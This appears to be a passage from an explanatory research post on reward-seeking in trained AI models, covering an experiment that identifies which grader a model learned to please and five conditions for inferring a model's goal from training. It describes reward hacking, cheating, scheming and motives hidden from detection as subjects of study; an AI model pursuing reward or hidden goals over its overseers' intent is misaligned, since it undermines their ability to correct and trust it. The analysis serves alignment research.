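To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but its results leaned slightly towards the grader for the model trained to please users. Their evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the information it was meant to change. They define a reward-seeker as a model whose behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, whether reward is its final aim or only a means. The experiments are therefore evidence against a pure kludge, but do not distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers.

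### What the long-run argument would have to show

To get from "training continued for a very long time" to "the model has this goal", someone would have to establish five things:

1. The training signal stayed fixed. This includes the tasks as well as the scoring rule, since moving the coin in 2% of levels changes which policies are best. Developers who find a model cheating and start to penalise it have also changed the signal. Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible reward-seeking may favour motives that are harder to notice.
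2. Training supplied enough variation. The model must have had a realistic chance of producing each better alternative, or of receiving it from examples. In *Countdown-Code*, the results depended on fewer than 200 examples that the researchers had not meant to include.
3. The signal has an end state that training can reach. A model trained against copies of itself may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses, in which no policy stays best. In other cases the best policy may exist, but small updates may lead elsewhere.
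4. The run lasted long enough. A flat reward curve may only be a plateau, and a goal can change while the score stays the same. In the o3 run, the influence of the grader was still growing between the early and late snapshots.
5. The behaviour reveals the goal. This needs tests in which the candidate goals call for different actions, or a well-supported account of which internal processes networks tend to learn. The CoinRun agent reliably reached the coin throughout its training levels, and the researchers discovered what it had learned only by moving the coin.
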